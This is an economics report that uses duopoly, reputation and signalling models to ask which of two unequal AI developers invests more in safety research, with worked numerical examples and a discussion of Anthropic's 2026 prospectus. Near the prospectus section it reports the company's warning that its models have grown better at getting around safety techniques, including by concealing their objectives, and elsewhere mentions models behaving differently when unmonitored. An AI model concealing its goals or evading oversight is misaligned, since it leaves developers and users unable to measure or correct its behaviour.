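Weak increasing dominance follows from four conditions: a firm's return on investment rises with its own position, that return falls with its rival's position, it also falls with its rival's investment, and investing does not cost the leader too much more than it costs the follower. Linear Cournot and Bertrand models meet the first three. In the Cournot example, the return on the leader's research rises by 0.57 for each unit of its own net value and falls by 0.14 for each unit of the follower's.

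The fourth condition is the most open to doubt, since the leader may have used up the easy gains. In the Cournot example, the leader's research would have to be about 1.8 times as expensive as the follower's before the two improved by the same amount, and about 2.6 times as expensive before they spent the same amount. Between those two figures, the leader spends more than the follower but improves less.

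If costs stay equal and the firms repeat the game from where they finished, without looking further ahead, the leader adds another 5.16 and the follower 1.73. The gap rises to 9.6. Firms that do look ahead may behave differently, because each can use its current research to influence what its rivals do later. Athey and Schmutzler show that the leader still invests more when there are two firms and profits are quadratic, as they are in the linear model. With more than two firms, or with other profit functions, the result can reverse if the firms are patient enough.

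A larger research budget does not guarantee a larger market share either. In the example, the leader's share of units rises from 66.7 to 70.3 percent, but it would have fallen to 63.1 percent if both firms had improved by 2.71, because an equal improvement adds proportionally more to the smaller firm's sales. Athey and Schmutzler conclude that a leader that invests more is more likely to gain share where improvements mainly take customers from rivals than where they enlarge the market.

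They also describe a market in which the leader invests less. If customers find it hard to switch, a firm can invest in loyal customers by charging low prices now. A firm that already has many of them loses more revenue from a price cut, so it charges more than its smaller rival. That argument concerns prices rather than research, but it is a reason not to expect every kind of lead to grow.

### Spreading the cost of research

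Economists have long found that larger firms do more research in many industries. Clancy's *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation* reproduces a well-known 1982 comparison of about 2,600 American manufacturing firms, in which research spending rose in proportion to sales. Larger firms also produced fewer inventions per dollar, and many economists took this as a sign that size does not help research.

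Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A reprise of size and R and D*, argue that the same facts imply an advantage to size, because a large firm can spread the cost of a research project over more output. Projects that would lose money at a small firm are therefore worth doing at a large one. Clancy and Dyèvre, in *Big firms have different incentives*, illustrate this with a process that saves a carmaker $1 per car. It is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1 million to a firm that expects to sell a million.

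The unequal duopoly shows both patterns. The leader gets 0.26 units of improvement per unit of money spent, and the follower gets 0.62. They are equally good at research, but the leader goes further along the same rising cost curve because the later improvements are still profitable at its scale. Although the leader spends more than five times as much as the follower, both spend 28 percent of their operating profit. Finding that two AI developers spend similar shares of their income on safety would therefore be consistent with the output effect.

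Cost spreading applies more or less strongly to safety research depending on whether the research cuts costs or improves quality. In a companion paper, *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries* (1996), Cohen and Klepper propose that the return on cost-reducing (process) research depends more on a firm's current output than the return on quality-improving (product) research does. A firm can sell or license a new product more easily than a new process, and a new product is more likely to bring growth, so a small firm might develop a better product in order to become large. Clancy and Dyèvre report some support from patents and older surveys, in which bigger firms devoted a larger share of their research to processes.

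The linear model does not capture this difference because it treats a cost cut and a quality gain as equivalent. Safety research that makes an existing service less error-prone looks more like the carmaker's process, since it improves responses to requests that customers already send. The return on research that would open a new market, for example by making a model reliable enough for hospital use, depends less on present sales, so the larger developer's advantage is weaker there.

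### Accidents as a unit cost

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies Cournot competition directly to AI safety. One provider sells access to a language model, and several firms build it into competing products. For example, rival travel agencies might use the same model to answer customers. The model lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency loses reputation or is fined. These losses correspond to the own-harm share L.

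The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms add safety training of their own and finally choose how much to sell. In slightly changed notation, a firm's unit cost is

c = c₀ + b / N^r

where c₀ is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the effective amount of safety data, b is the accident cost per unit when N is 1, and r measures how quickly accidents fall as data increase. With r = 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost. Tsoy takes this form from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grow.

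A firm that pays λ for each data point aims for

N = (r·b·S / λ)^(1/(1 + r))

S is the profit the firm gains from a small cut in unit cost. With two firms and a market of size M, S equals 4Mq/(4 − g²), the output effect from the unequal duopoly multiplied by M. The provider's data count towards N, but less than the firm's own data because they fit its task less closely. The firm buys only the data it still lacks.

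N rises with the size of the market and falls with the number of competitors, because it depends on how much each firm sells. With r = 1 and g = 0.5, going from two firms to four reduces each firm's target by about an eighth. The firms still invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, since part of each one's gain comes from taking sales from the others. In a duopoly with the same r and g, the excess is 15 percent.

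The main analysis assumes identical firms, so it cannot show which invests more. An appendix lets their costs differ, and each firm's target for safety data then rises with its own output. If one firm sells twice as much as another and r = 1, it aims for 41 percent more safety data. The difference is much smaller than in the linear example, where the leader improved more than twice as much as the follower. This is partly because Tsoy assumes the model gives no firm a decisive advantage over the others, which makes each firm's investment independent of its rivals' investment and removes the feedback that widened the gap in the duopoly.

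A frontier developer corresponds to the provider in this model, not to the travel agencies. In the main model, the provider pays nothing for accidents. It invests in safety because clients will pay higher fees for a safer AI model. Its safety training benefits every client, so it invests more when it has more clients. With enough clients, it may do so much safety training that the clients do none themselves.

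A larger market leads the provider to invest more only when its clients have stopped doing their own training. While clients still train, extra data from the provider mostly save them from buying data, so the provider's investment depends on how many clients it has and what data cost them, not on how much they sell. This suggests that a "larger" AI developer should sometimes mean one with more business customers, rather than one that handles more requests.

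The provider may still invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of its training but bargains for only part of the benefit. Suppose it has the same bargaining power as its clients, it charges a subscription, and the square root of its data counts towards N. As long as the clients still do some training, it collects half of what they save and supplies a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. Fierce competition among the clients can raise its investment, because each client then values safety more than the industry as a whole does. If the provider becomes liable for part of the accident costs that its clients now bear, its fee rises to cover that part and nothing else changes.

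The model has only one provider, so it does not show which of two AI developers would invest more in safety. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers, in which competition lowers their fees but does not change safety investment. Applying the single provider's formula separately to each of two developers would imply that the one with more clients invests more, but that goes beyond what the paper shows. The paper also covers only smaller errors that fall steadily with more data, not catastrophic risks, so it supports the output effect for everyday reliability but not for rare disasters.

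### What a leader has to lose

The discussion so far has covered research that adds to a product the firm already sells. If research instead produces a replacement, the leader loses the profit from its old product, and the follower has less to lose. This is the replacement effect, which goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Clancy and Dyèvre suggest a possible example in Google, which seems to have invested too little in the technology behind ChatGPT because chatbots threatened its income from search advertising.

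They also cite two more systematic studies. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) found that drug companies were more likely to abandon research projects they had bought if the projects overlapped with their own drugs. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) found that inventors who moved to large, old firms applied for 6 percent fewer patents and earned 13 percent more than similar inventors who moved to young firms. Both studies are consistent with the replacement effect, but neither cleanly separates it from other differences between large and small firms.

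The linear model reproduces the effect. In this example, the leader and follower are Cournot competitors that start with net values of 12 and 8. A breakthrough would raise the net value of whichever firm gets it to 16, an improvement of 4 for the leader or 8 for the follower. The table shows the value of the breakthrough to each firm, compared first with nobody getting it and then with the rival getting it.

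| Substitutability | Alternative to winning | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | nobody gets it | 27.3 | 41.0 |
| g = 0.5 | rival gets it | 37.5 | 43.5 |
| g = 1 | nobody gets it | 35.6 | 42.7 |
| g = 1 | rival gets it | 56.9 | 44.4 |

The follower gains more from the breakthrough at both levels of substitutability if the alternative is that nobody gets it. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to this argument in 1982 by pointing to what the leader loses if a rival wins. According to *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, they argued that the patent system can lead a monopolist to outspend potential rivals even when the monopolist is worse at research. The last row of the table shows why. With identical products, the leader would pay up to 56.9 to be the winner, and the follower only 44.4. At g = 0.5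 the follower still has more at stake, because a better rival takes fewer of the leader's customers. In this example, the leader has more at stake once g exceeds about 0.70.

Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that research is uncertain. A leader bidding for a patent at auction knows that a rival will get it otherwise. A leader funding research doesn't know this, because nobody may succeed for a while, and until someone does, the leader keeps earning its existing profit. Doing more research tends to end that profit sooner. In Reinganum's model, the leader invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time.

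Suppose success in the breakthrough example is uncertain. The firms sell identical products and have the same chance of success, and a coin toss decides who gets the patent if both succeed. The follower then has the stronger incentive to invest if that chance is below 53 percent, and the leader does if it is higher. Gilbert and Newbery's argument works best when a rival is almost certain to find the answer soon. It may therefore apply to a safety method that several developers are close to perfecting, but hardly to one that nobody yet knows how to build.

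The replacement effect is also less likely to overturn the ranking when research improves an existing model than when it creates a new one. A developer that makes its current model follow instructions more reliably keeps its existing sales and earns more on them. The effect can reverse even for wholly new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* analyses a new product that competes with an old one and finds that a monopolist selling both can gain more from the invention than a firm that would sell only the new one. In one of its models, this happens exactly when the new product is better than the old one.

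A follower might also skip the steps that the leader took. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) contrasts two kinds of patent race from earlier work. In the first, from Gilbert and Newbery, the outcome of research is certain, and even a tiny advantage lets the leader deter its rival while otherwise behaving like a monopolist. In the second, past research does not affect a firm's present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete hard until one succeeds.

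Many models of economic growth resemble the second kind. *Essays on Competition, Innovation and Growth* (Zanchettin, 2005) surveys models in which patents disclose each discovery, so anyone can try to improve on the best existing technology. Published safety methods make AI research somewhat similar. But a developer's records of its own model's failures stay private, which gives the leader a more lasting advantage. A follower may also try to catch up by cutting safety work, as in race models.

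Athey and Schmutzler point out that when research is uncertain, a follower can overtake the leader by luck, and the new leader then has the greater reason to invest. The output effect remains after this leapfrogging, but it favors a different firm. On this argument, we would expect the developer that sells the most now to invest the most, even if another sold more a year ago.

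## The case that the developer selling trust invests more

The output effect favours whichever developer sells the most. But a hospital may be willing to pay much more than a hobbyist for the same improvement in safety. If so, the developer that serves buyers like hospitals may gain most from making its model safer, even if it sells less. Economists analyse such markets with models of vertical differentiation.

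### Why the follower stays behind

Avner Shaked and John Sutton's classic 1982 paper, *Relaxing Price Competition through Product Differentiation*, models firms that decide how good to make their products before they set prices. The firms choose different qualities and serve different buyers, to avoid the undercutting that would follow if their products were equally good.

*Intensity of competition and the choice between product and process innovation* (Bonanno and Haworth, 1998) uses a simpler version that shows what this means for research. Its set-up comes from earlier work by Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen. Two developers sell models, and the leader is now the one with the better model. The leader's model has quality h, and the follower's has a lower quality, l. Buyers' taste for quality, t, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A hobbyist might have a taste of 0.1 and a hospital 0.9. Each buyer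 buys at most one model, gaining t·h − p₁ from the leader's model at price p₁ or t·l − p₂ from the follower's at price p₂. We assume production costs nothing, to keep the formulas short.

A buyer with taste (p₁ − p₂)/(h − l) finds the two models equally attractive. Everyone with a stronger taste buys from the leader. Those with a weaker taste buy from the follower, down to a taste of p₂/l, below which people buy nothing. When each firm sets its best price given the other's, profits per potential buyer are

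leader: 4h²(h − l) / (4h − l)²

follower: hl(h − l) / (4h − l)²

Both formulas contain the factor h − l, so both firms earn nothing if their products are equally good. The table starts from invented qualities of 1 and 0.5 and raises each in turn by 0.05.

| | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (h = 1, l = 0.5) | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.1633 | 0.0204 |
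| Leader improves (h = 1.05) | 0.312 | 0.074 | 0.1772 | 0.0211 |
| Follower improves (l = 0.55) | 0.261 | 0.072 | 0.1512 | 0.0208 |

The improvement adds about 0.0139 to the leader's profit and 0.0004 to the follower's, so it is worth more than thirty times as much to the leader. In the linear model, a small improvement would be worth about twice as much to the leader, because the leader sells exactly twice as many units as the follower.

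Most of the difference comes from how the rival changes its price. When the follower's product improves, the leader stands to lose customers and cuts its price from 0.286 to 0.261, so the follower can charge hardly more than before for a product that is 10 percent better. When the leader's product improves, the two products become less alike and both prices rise. The follower gains more from the leader's improvement (0.0007) than from its own.

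The follower's profit is highest when its quality is four sevenths of the leader's, or about 0.57 in the example. Raising quality beyond that point lowers its profit. At a quality of 0.9 it would earn 0.0094, less than half of what it earns at 0.5. Bonanno and Haworth note that Shaked and Sutton, among others, showed that a low-quality firm competing on price may turn down an improvement that costs it nothing. A cheaper AI developer could therefore have reason to ignore a published safety method even if adopting it were free.

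That conclusion depends on price competition. If the same two firms choose quantities instead, the improvement is worth 0.0127 to the leader and 0.0054 to the follower. The leader still gains more, but the follower's profit rises with its quality until it matches the leader's quality. Horizontal differences should weaken the result too. A developer whose model suits programmers can make it safer without starting a price war with one whose model suits novelists.

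The argument also assumes that the trusted developer has the better product overall. The theory has a single measure of quality, while buyers of AI care about both capability and safety. A developer with an excellent safety record and a mediocre model could be the follower, and under the theory it would then have little reason to improve either. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems to want both capability and safety. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026), which draws on a version of the company's share prospectus seen by Reuters, Anthropic argues that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer.

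### If the trusted developer is smaller

With no production costs, the leader in this model is always the larger firm, so the example cannot separate the effect of trust from the effect of size. Suppose the trusted developer's AI model costs 0.4 per unit to run and its rival's costs 0.05. Under price competition, the trusted developer now sells 0.26 units per potential buyer and the rival sells 0.43. An improvement of 0.05 still adds more profit for the trusted developer (0.0097) than for the rival (0.0070).

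The advantage disappears if the trusted developer becomes much smaller. At a unit cost of 0.46, it sells less than half as much as its rival, and the same improvement is worth slightly more to the rival. Under quantity competition, the advantage is already gone at a unit cost of 0.4, where the trusted developer would gain 0.0095 from the improvement and the rival 0.0098. So a small trusted developer may invest more than a larger rival, but mainly if they compete on price and the trusted developer isn't too small.

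The linear model can also include trust, through the verified share v. When buyers paid for every improvement in full, the Cournot firms with net values of 12 and 8 improved by 3.82 and 1.61. If buyers recognise only half of the larger developer's safety improvements but all of the smaller one's, because it has a better reputation, the larger developer improves by 1.46 and the smaller by 1.92. With the larger developer's share still at half, the smaller one does more research as long as buyers recognise at least about 86 percent of its improvements.

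This second argument requires buyers to believe one developer much more than the other, so it depends on how well buyers can judge safety. It doesn't require buyers with different tastes or a rival that stays behind.

### Quality research or cost research

A developer can also invest in making its service cheaper to run. Bonanno and Haworth asked which kind of research each firm would choose. In their model, one of the two firms can carry out either a given cost cut or a given quality improvement, and both projects cost the same. Higher quality also raises the unit cost.

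They found that the form of competition sometimes changes whether a firm chooses quality or the cost cut. When it does, the high-quality firm chooses quality under Bertrand competition and the cost cut under Cournot competition. The low-quality firm does the opposite.

An invented example shows both reversals. The high-quality firm has a quality of 1 and a unit cost of 0.2, and it can either cut that cost by 0.05 or raise its quality by 0.08. The low-quality firm has a quality of 0.5 and a unit cost of 0.05, and it can either cut that cost by 0.02 or raise its quality by 0.05.

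| Firm | Competition | Gain from cost cut | Gain from quality | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | Bertrand | 0.0193 | 0.0204 | Quality |
| High quality | Cournot | 0.0196 | 0.0191 | Cost cut |
| Low quality | Bertrand | 0.0057 | 0.0029 | Cost cut |
| Low quality | Cournot | 0.0068 | 0.0071 | Quality |

Under Bertrand competition, when one firm cuts its costs, its rival lowers its price. The high-quality firm can avoid this by improving its product instead, which widens the quality gap and lets it charge more. If the low-quality firm improves its product, the gap narrows and the firm takes revenue directly from its rival, which responds more aggressively than it would to a cost cut.

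Under Cournot competition, cost research no longer sets off a price war, which makes it more attractive to the high-quality firm. The low-quality firm can also catch up without provoking a price cut. Bonanno and Haworth admit that this explanation is partial, because under Cournot competition the rival's response helps the high-quality firm whichever project it chooses.

They also found that any given cost cut is worth more under Cournot than under Bertrand competition, however close the two products are in quality. Bester and Petrakis found an exception for very similar products, but it does not arise here because the products in their model differ horizontally, while these differ vertically.

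The results partly support the case for the trusted developer. If AI developers compete on price, the one with the better model tends to invest in quality research, which includes most safety work, and the other in cutting its costs. But a large enough cost cut will attract either firm under either form of competition. The duopoly model also compares two projects of equal cost, so it cannot show which firm has the larger research budget.

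The prediction is less certain when both firms choose their type of research at the same time. Weiß's *Adoption of Product and Process Innovations in Differentiated Markets* describes an extension by Filippini and Martini (2002) with three equilibria. In two of them, both firms choose the same kind of research. In the third, the high-quality firm improves its product and the low-quality firm cuts its costs. Competition on quality becomes less intense only in this third equilibrium.

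Weiß also studied two firms that start with equal costs and can each develop a more distinctive product, cut costs or do nothing. They tend to develop new products when their existing ones are similar and to cut costs when their products already differ. A more distinctive product helps the rival too, because the two firms then compete less directly. Two developers with nearly interchangeable models might therefore both gain if one built a reputation for safety, but the gain would shrink if the other built the same reputation.

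### Two AI developers that choose capability, then price

Gui and Dai (2026) apply this order of decisions to AI in *Power Couple?*, a paper mainly about electricity. A developer chooses a level of capability between 0 and 1, and each further step takes at least as much extra computing, and therefore energy, as the one before. More capable models also bring in more revenue, so the developer weighs the extra revenue against the energy bill.

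In an extension, two developers choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Gui and Dai find that competition can lower the return on capability because each developer gets only part of the market and because revenue can rise more slowly with capability when both scale up. Both effects make developers more sensitive to the cost of energy.

How much this matters depends on the size of the market. In Gui and Dai's numerical experiments, a small market may have room for only one developer. In a medium-sized market, competition limits capability enough that renewable power can cover all of at least one developer's energy use. In a large market, demand leads both developers to keep scaling up, even if that means using fossil power. In one calibrated case, this happens once the market potential exceeds $170.5 billion, which they consider plausible.

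The vertical example gives a similar result when both firms improve together. A monopolist with a quality of 1 would earn 0.25, and a 5 percent increase in quality would add 0.0125. If both duopolists raise their quality by 5 percent, the leader gains only 0.0082 and the follower 0.0010. If the leader alone improves, it gains 0.0139, more than the monopolist's 0.0125. Competition therefore weakens the trusted developer's incentive to improve if its rival improves at the same rate, but strengthens it if the rival's quality doesn't change.

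Gui and Dai's model does not include safety. Their result applies to safety only to the extent that buyers pay for it as they pay for capability, and they give no evidence on whether buyers do.

### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes that competition will spread safety work from one developer to the others. In 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to match safeguards to its models' capabilities, and said it hoped other developers would adopt the same standard. This could create a "race to the top", in which competitive pressure leads developers to solve safety problems. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has described the idea as setting an example that pushes other developers to do the right thing.

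The argument has two steps, and vertical differentiation supports the first better than the second. The first is that a developer can do well by being safer. The table of prices and profits supports this, provided buyers notice the improvement. The second is that rivals will follow. Under price competition the follower has little reason to, and if it did, the leader would earn less. In the example, the leader's profit falls from 0.163 to 0.151 when the follower catches up by 0.05. If safety is profitable because it sets Anthropic apart, Anthropic earns less from it as the race to the top succeeds.

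The two steps fit together better under Cournot competition, where the follower does gain from catching up. Rivals may also copy a safety practice for reasons outside the product market, such as hiring researchers who care about it or meeting what regulators come to expect. This copying could raise safety spending across the industry, but it doesn't imply that the trusted developer will keep spending the most.

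### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus, made public in October 2026, is a useful check on the first step, because a company selling shares has reason to point out what its customers will pay for. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic presents safety as a matter of purpose and governance. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Trustees with no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of its board. These arrangements might make Anthropic's promises more credible to customers, but the company presents them there as a commitment to responsible development, not as a reason to buy Claude.

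Where Anthropic's risk factors discuss customers, they present its safety position as a possible disadvantage. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns the dispute could harm its reputation however the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. Stanciuc (2026) quotes a broader warning in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, that the company's stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

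The dispute shows that a developer can lose a large buyer by taking a principled position. It reveals less about safety-relevant research, because the government objected to limits on its use of the models. A customer may dislike those limits and still value a model that follows instructions reliably.

Nolan also reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. If so, the company may find it harder to show customers what its safety research has achieved.

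Securities law requires companies to warn investors about risks, so the prospectus's emphasis on risk is weak evidence about what customers value. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, says about 30 percent of the text is about risk and objects that it covers harm to other people only where that harm might cost Anthropic money. In this report's terms, the prospectus covers the own-harm share and omits losses that fall on third parties.

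In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is trying to look like a normal company in its prospectus, downplaying both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company, but will take the other steps in its proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers reward caution enough to cover its cost. However, Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, who may dislike spending on safety even where customers like the result.

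### Whether buyers pay for safety

Buyers worry about some of the problems that safety-relevant research addresses. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 organisations in the first half of 2026, in which 55 percent named reliability and the handling of hallucinations (confident false answers) as a leading obstacle to adopting generative AI, and 53 percent named privacy and security. These figures suggest that a more reliable model would attract customers. But the survey did not cover prices, and a company that worries about false answers may check the output itself instead of paying for a better model.

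Anthropic charges premium prices, but the premium may have little to do with safety. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) describes an investment in the company as a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify those prices while cheaper alternatives improve. Mowshowitz similarly links the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to models that compared less well with rivals in practical use, and mentions problems with data retention in one of them. Customers may therefore care how a developer handles their data, but that is different from how safely its model behaves.

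Some safety measures make a product less pleasant to use. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic promoted new models in September 2026 partly by promising fewer interruptions from safeguards. It expected 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. OpenAI, by contrast, warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse.

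Anthropic evidently thought customers would welcome fewer interruptions, but the percentages alone don't show how it achieved them. It may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would be a good example of safety-relevant capability research that buyers value. Or it may have simply relaxed the safeguards, which would make the product more convenient for customers but might expose outsiders to more risk.

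None of this evidence shows that buyers pay more for a safer model. A study would have to compare what they pay for models of similar capability that differ in safety, or ask them to choose between such models at different prices. For now, the case that the developer selling trust invests more is most plausible for reliability, which customers notice in their daily work and say they worry about. It is much weaker for research on rare failures that most customers will never see.

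## The case that unverifiable safety breaks the prediction

Both arguments so far depend on buyers noticing that a model has become safer. If they don't notice, a developer can spend heavily on safety without being able to raise its price. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mostly for used cars, repairs and medical care. Their work suggests that which of two unequal developers invests more in safety may depend on whose safety claims buyers believe, as well as on who sells more.

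### What buyers can judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided product qualities by when the buyer can judge them. Buyers can check a search quality, such as the style of a dress, before they pay, but they learn about an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna, only afterwards. Both examples come from Nelson's *Advertising as Information*. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which stay hidden even after use.

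Car repair is a standard example. A driver who has paid for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one could have been repaired, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that such worries persist after the bill is paid. The driver's problem is not knowing what the car needs. AI safety is mostly closer to buying organic eggs, where buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it.

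Customers can judge some safety properties more easily than others. A free trial can show whether a model refuses ordinary medical questions, and daily use reveals invented references and ignored instructions. But customers may never learn whether the model would help a skilled attacker or behave differently without signs that it was being monitored.

Customers also have trouble detecting rare failures. Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a month. If its model makes a certain mistake once in a hundred requests, the company sees that mistake about 100 times in the first month. If the model fails catastrophically once in ten million requests, the company would wait 83 years on average to see it happen. Even a rival model with ten times the risk would run for about eight years on average before the company saw a catastrophic failure. The developer serves many customers, so it can detect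 these failures much sooner than any one of them.

Nelson argues that a buyer's main power over experience qualities is to stop buying. The risk of losing customers gives a developer good reason to reduce invented references, but little reason to prevent a failure that none of its customers has seen.

### How the ranking reverses

The linear model needs one change to include this. Let s be the true improvement in safety. It still costs k·s²/2, but it raises net value by only (v + L)·s, because the developer gains only what buyers pay for the improvement and its own savings in accident costs.

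A small rise in net value still increases firm i's profit at the rate 4qᵢ/(4 − g²), so a small rise in true safety increases it at vᵢ + Lᵢ times that rate. Setting this equal to the cost of the next step, k·sᵢ, gives

sᵢ = 4(vᵢ + Lᵢ)·qᵢ / [(4 − g²)·k]

The invented developers from before have net values of 12 and 8, with g = 0.5 and k = 2. If buyers recognise a fifth of the larger developer's safety improvements and four fifths of the smaller one's, and neither developer bears any accident costs, the formula becomes s₁ = 0.107·q₁ and s₂ = 0.427·q₂. Sales also depend on the improvements, so we solve for both together. The larger developer sells 5.25 units and improves safety by 0.56, while the smaller one sells 3.24 units and improves it by 1.38. The smaller developer spends about six times as much on safety research despite selling less.

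Low verifiability alone doesn't reverse the ranking. If buyers recognised only a fifth of both developers' improvements, the larger developer would still do about twice as much research as the smaller (0.57 against 0.29), though both would do far less than the 3.82 and 1.61 they chose when buyers paid in full. With the larger developer's verified share at 0.2, the smaller one does more research once its own share passes about 0.39.

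The two claims to test are that hidden safety reduces research at both developers and that it reduces research more at the larger one. Economic theory supports the first much better than the second.

### When buyers assume the worst

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Suppose half the AI models on sale are safe. They cost their sellers 8 per unit and are worth 10 to buyers. The other half are unsafe, cost 2 and are worth 4. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most 7, the average value. This doesn't cover the cost of a safe model, so the sellers of safe models withdraw. Buyers then realise that only unsafe models are left and pay at most 4. The market loses the gain of 2 that each sale of a safe model would have created.

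In this example, safety raises the cost of every unit, but much AI safety research is a one-off cost of training. A developer that has already paid it has no reason to withdraw its model. Buyers' inability to verify safety instead weakens the developer's incentive to do the research in the first place. If buyers ignore safety completely and the developers bear no accident costs, v and L are both zero and neither firm does any safety research, so there is no ranking to predict.

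Akerlof also described ways in which markets cope with the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names.

### Reputation and its price

A developer with regular customers risks losing future sales if they stop trusting it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that risk is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, a firm promises high quality but can save money by secretly supplying the minimum. If it cheats, all buyers find out after one period and never trust it again.

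Even so, firms cheat if the price only just covers the cost of high quality, because the future sales they would lose earn no profit. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium large enough that a firm would lose more in future profit by cheating than it would gain immediately.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for an article published in 1983, derived the size of the premium for a competitive market. Write C for the unit cost of high quality, C₀ for the unit cost of the lowest quality allowed, and r for the interest rate per period. If buyers always discover the true quality after one period, the price that keeps a firm honest is

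C + r·(C − C₀)

If buyers discover true quality only with probability d in each period, r/d replaces r. Suppose C is 10, C₀ is 6 and the interest rate r is 5 percent. If buyers always discover the truth, the price is 10.20. If they discover it one time in ten, the price is 12, and if they discover it one time in a hundred, it is 30. Shapiro mentions safety features as an example of qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase. Reputation can therefore support work on everyday reliability with a small price premium, but it would take a very large premium to support preventing disasters that most customers will never see.

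Neither of these papers compares a large firm with a small one, but their logic tends to favour the larger developer. Skipping a research project saves roughly the same amount at either firm, while losing customers' trust costs more at the firm with higher profits. Before any research, the larger developer in the example earns 28.4 per period and the smaller one 7.1. (In Klein and Leffler's model, cheating saves money on each unit sold, so the temptation also grows with size.)

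Klein and Leffler also point out that if customers disappointed by one product stop buying a firm's other products, the firm risks its whole brand on each one. Buyers who reason this way should trust the larger developer more, which makes the reversal less likely. The smaller developer would need to earn trust another way, such as through a binding charter or a record of costly decisions.

### Effort moves to what buyers can measure

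The verified share varies across a developer's safety work. Buyers may recognise nearly all of an improvement in reliability but none of an improvement in resistance to rare attacks. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). For example, if a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

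The same can happen inside an AI developer. Let m be the amount of safety research whose results buyers can measure and u the amount whose results they can't. Suppose the total cost is

m² + u² + m·u

The last term means that each kind of research makes the other more expensive, because both need the same researchers and computers. Each unit of measured research returns 3, and each unit of unmeasured research returns 2 by lowering accident costs. The developer does 1.33 units of measured research and 0.33 of unmeasured research.

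Now a better benchmark raises the return on measured research to 4. The developer does 2 units of measured research and stops doing unmeasured research. Total research rises from 1.67 to 2. But if unmeasured research prevents three times as much harm per unit as measured research, the harm prevented falls from 2.33 to 2.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better to weaken the reward for the measured task, or to give the two tasks to different people, but a market has no employer to do this. The problem also complicates comparisons between developers, because the one with the best published safety scores may have earned them partly by neglecting what the scores don't measure.

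### Prices as signals

Buyers who cannot see safety may try to infer it from the price. Daughety and Reinganum studied this in *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signaling* (2005, final version 2008), for firms that compete on price and face linear demand like that of the shared model. Each firm's product is randomly assigned high or low quality, and neither buyers nor rivals can see which. High quality costs more to produce.

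A high-quality firm can prove its quality by setting a price so high, and selling so little, that a low-quality firm would rather charge less and let buyers recognise its low quality. Suppose buyers would pay at most 10 for the first unit of a safe model and 8 for the first unit of a less safe one. The safe model costs 1 per unit to run, the less safe one costs nothing, and g is 0.5. Each developer has an even chance of having a safe model. The table shows the outcome when one has a safe model and the other doesn't.

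| | Safe: price | Safe: sales | Safe: profit | Less safe: price | Less safe: sales | Less safe: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers see safety directly | 4.13 | 4.18 | 13.1 | 2.53 | 3.38 | 8.6 |
| Buyers infer safety from price | 6.56 | 1.21 | 6.7 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 13.1 |

Buyers know which model is safer in both rows, since they can infer it from the price in the second. But the safe developer has to give up most of its sales to convince them. Daughety and Reinganum prove that in their model the low-quality firm always sells more and earns more when buyers can't see quality. Both firms also charge higher prices.

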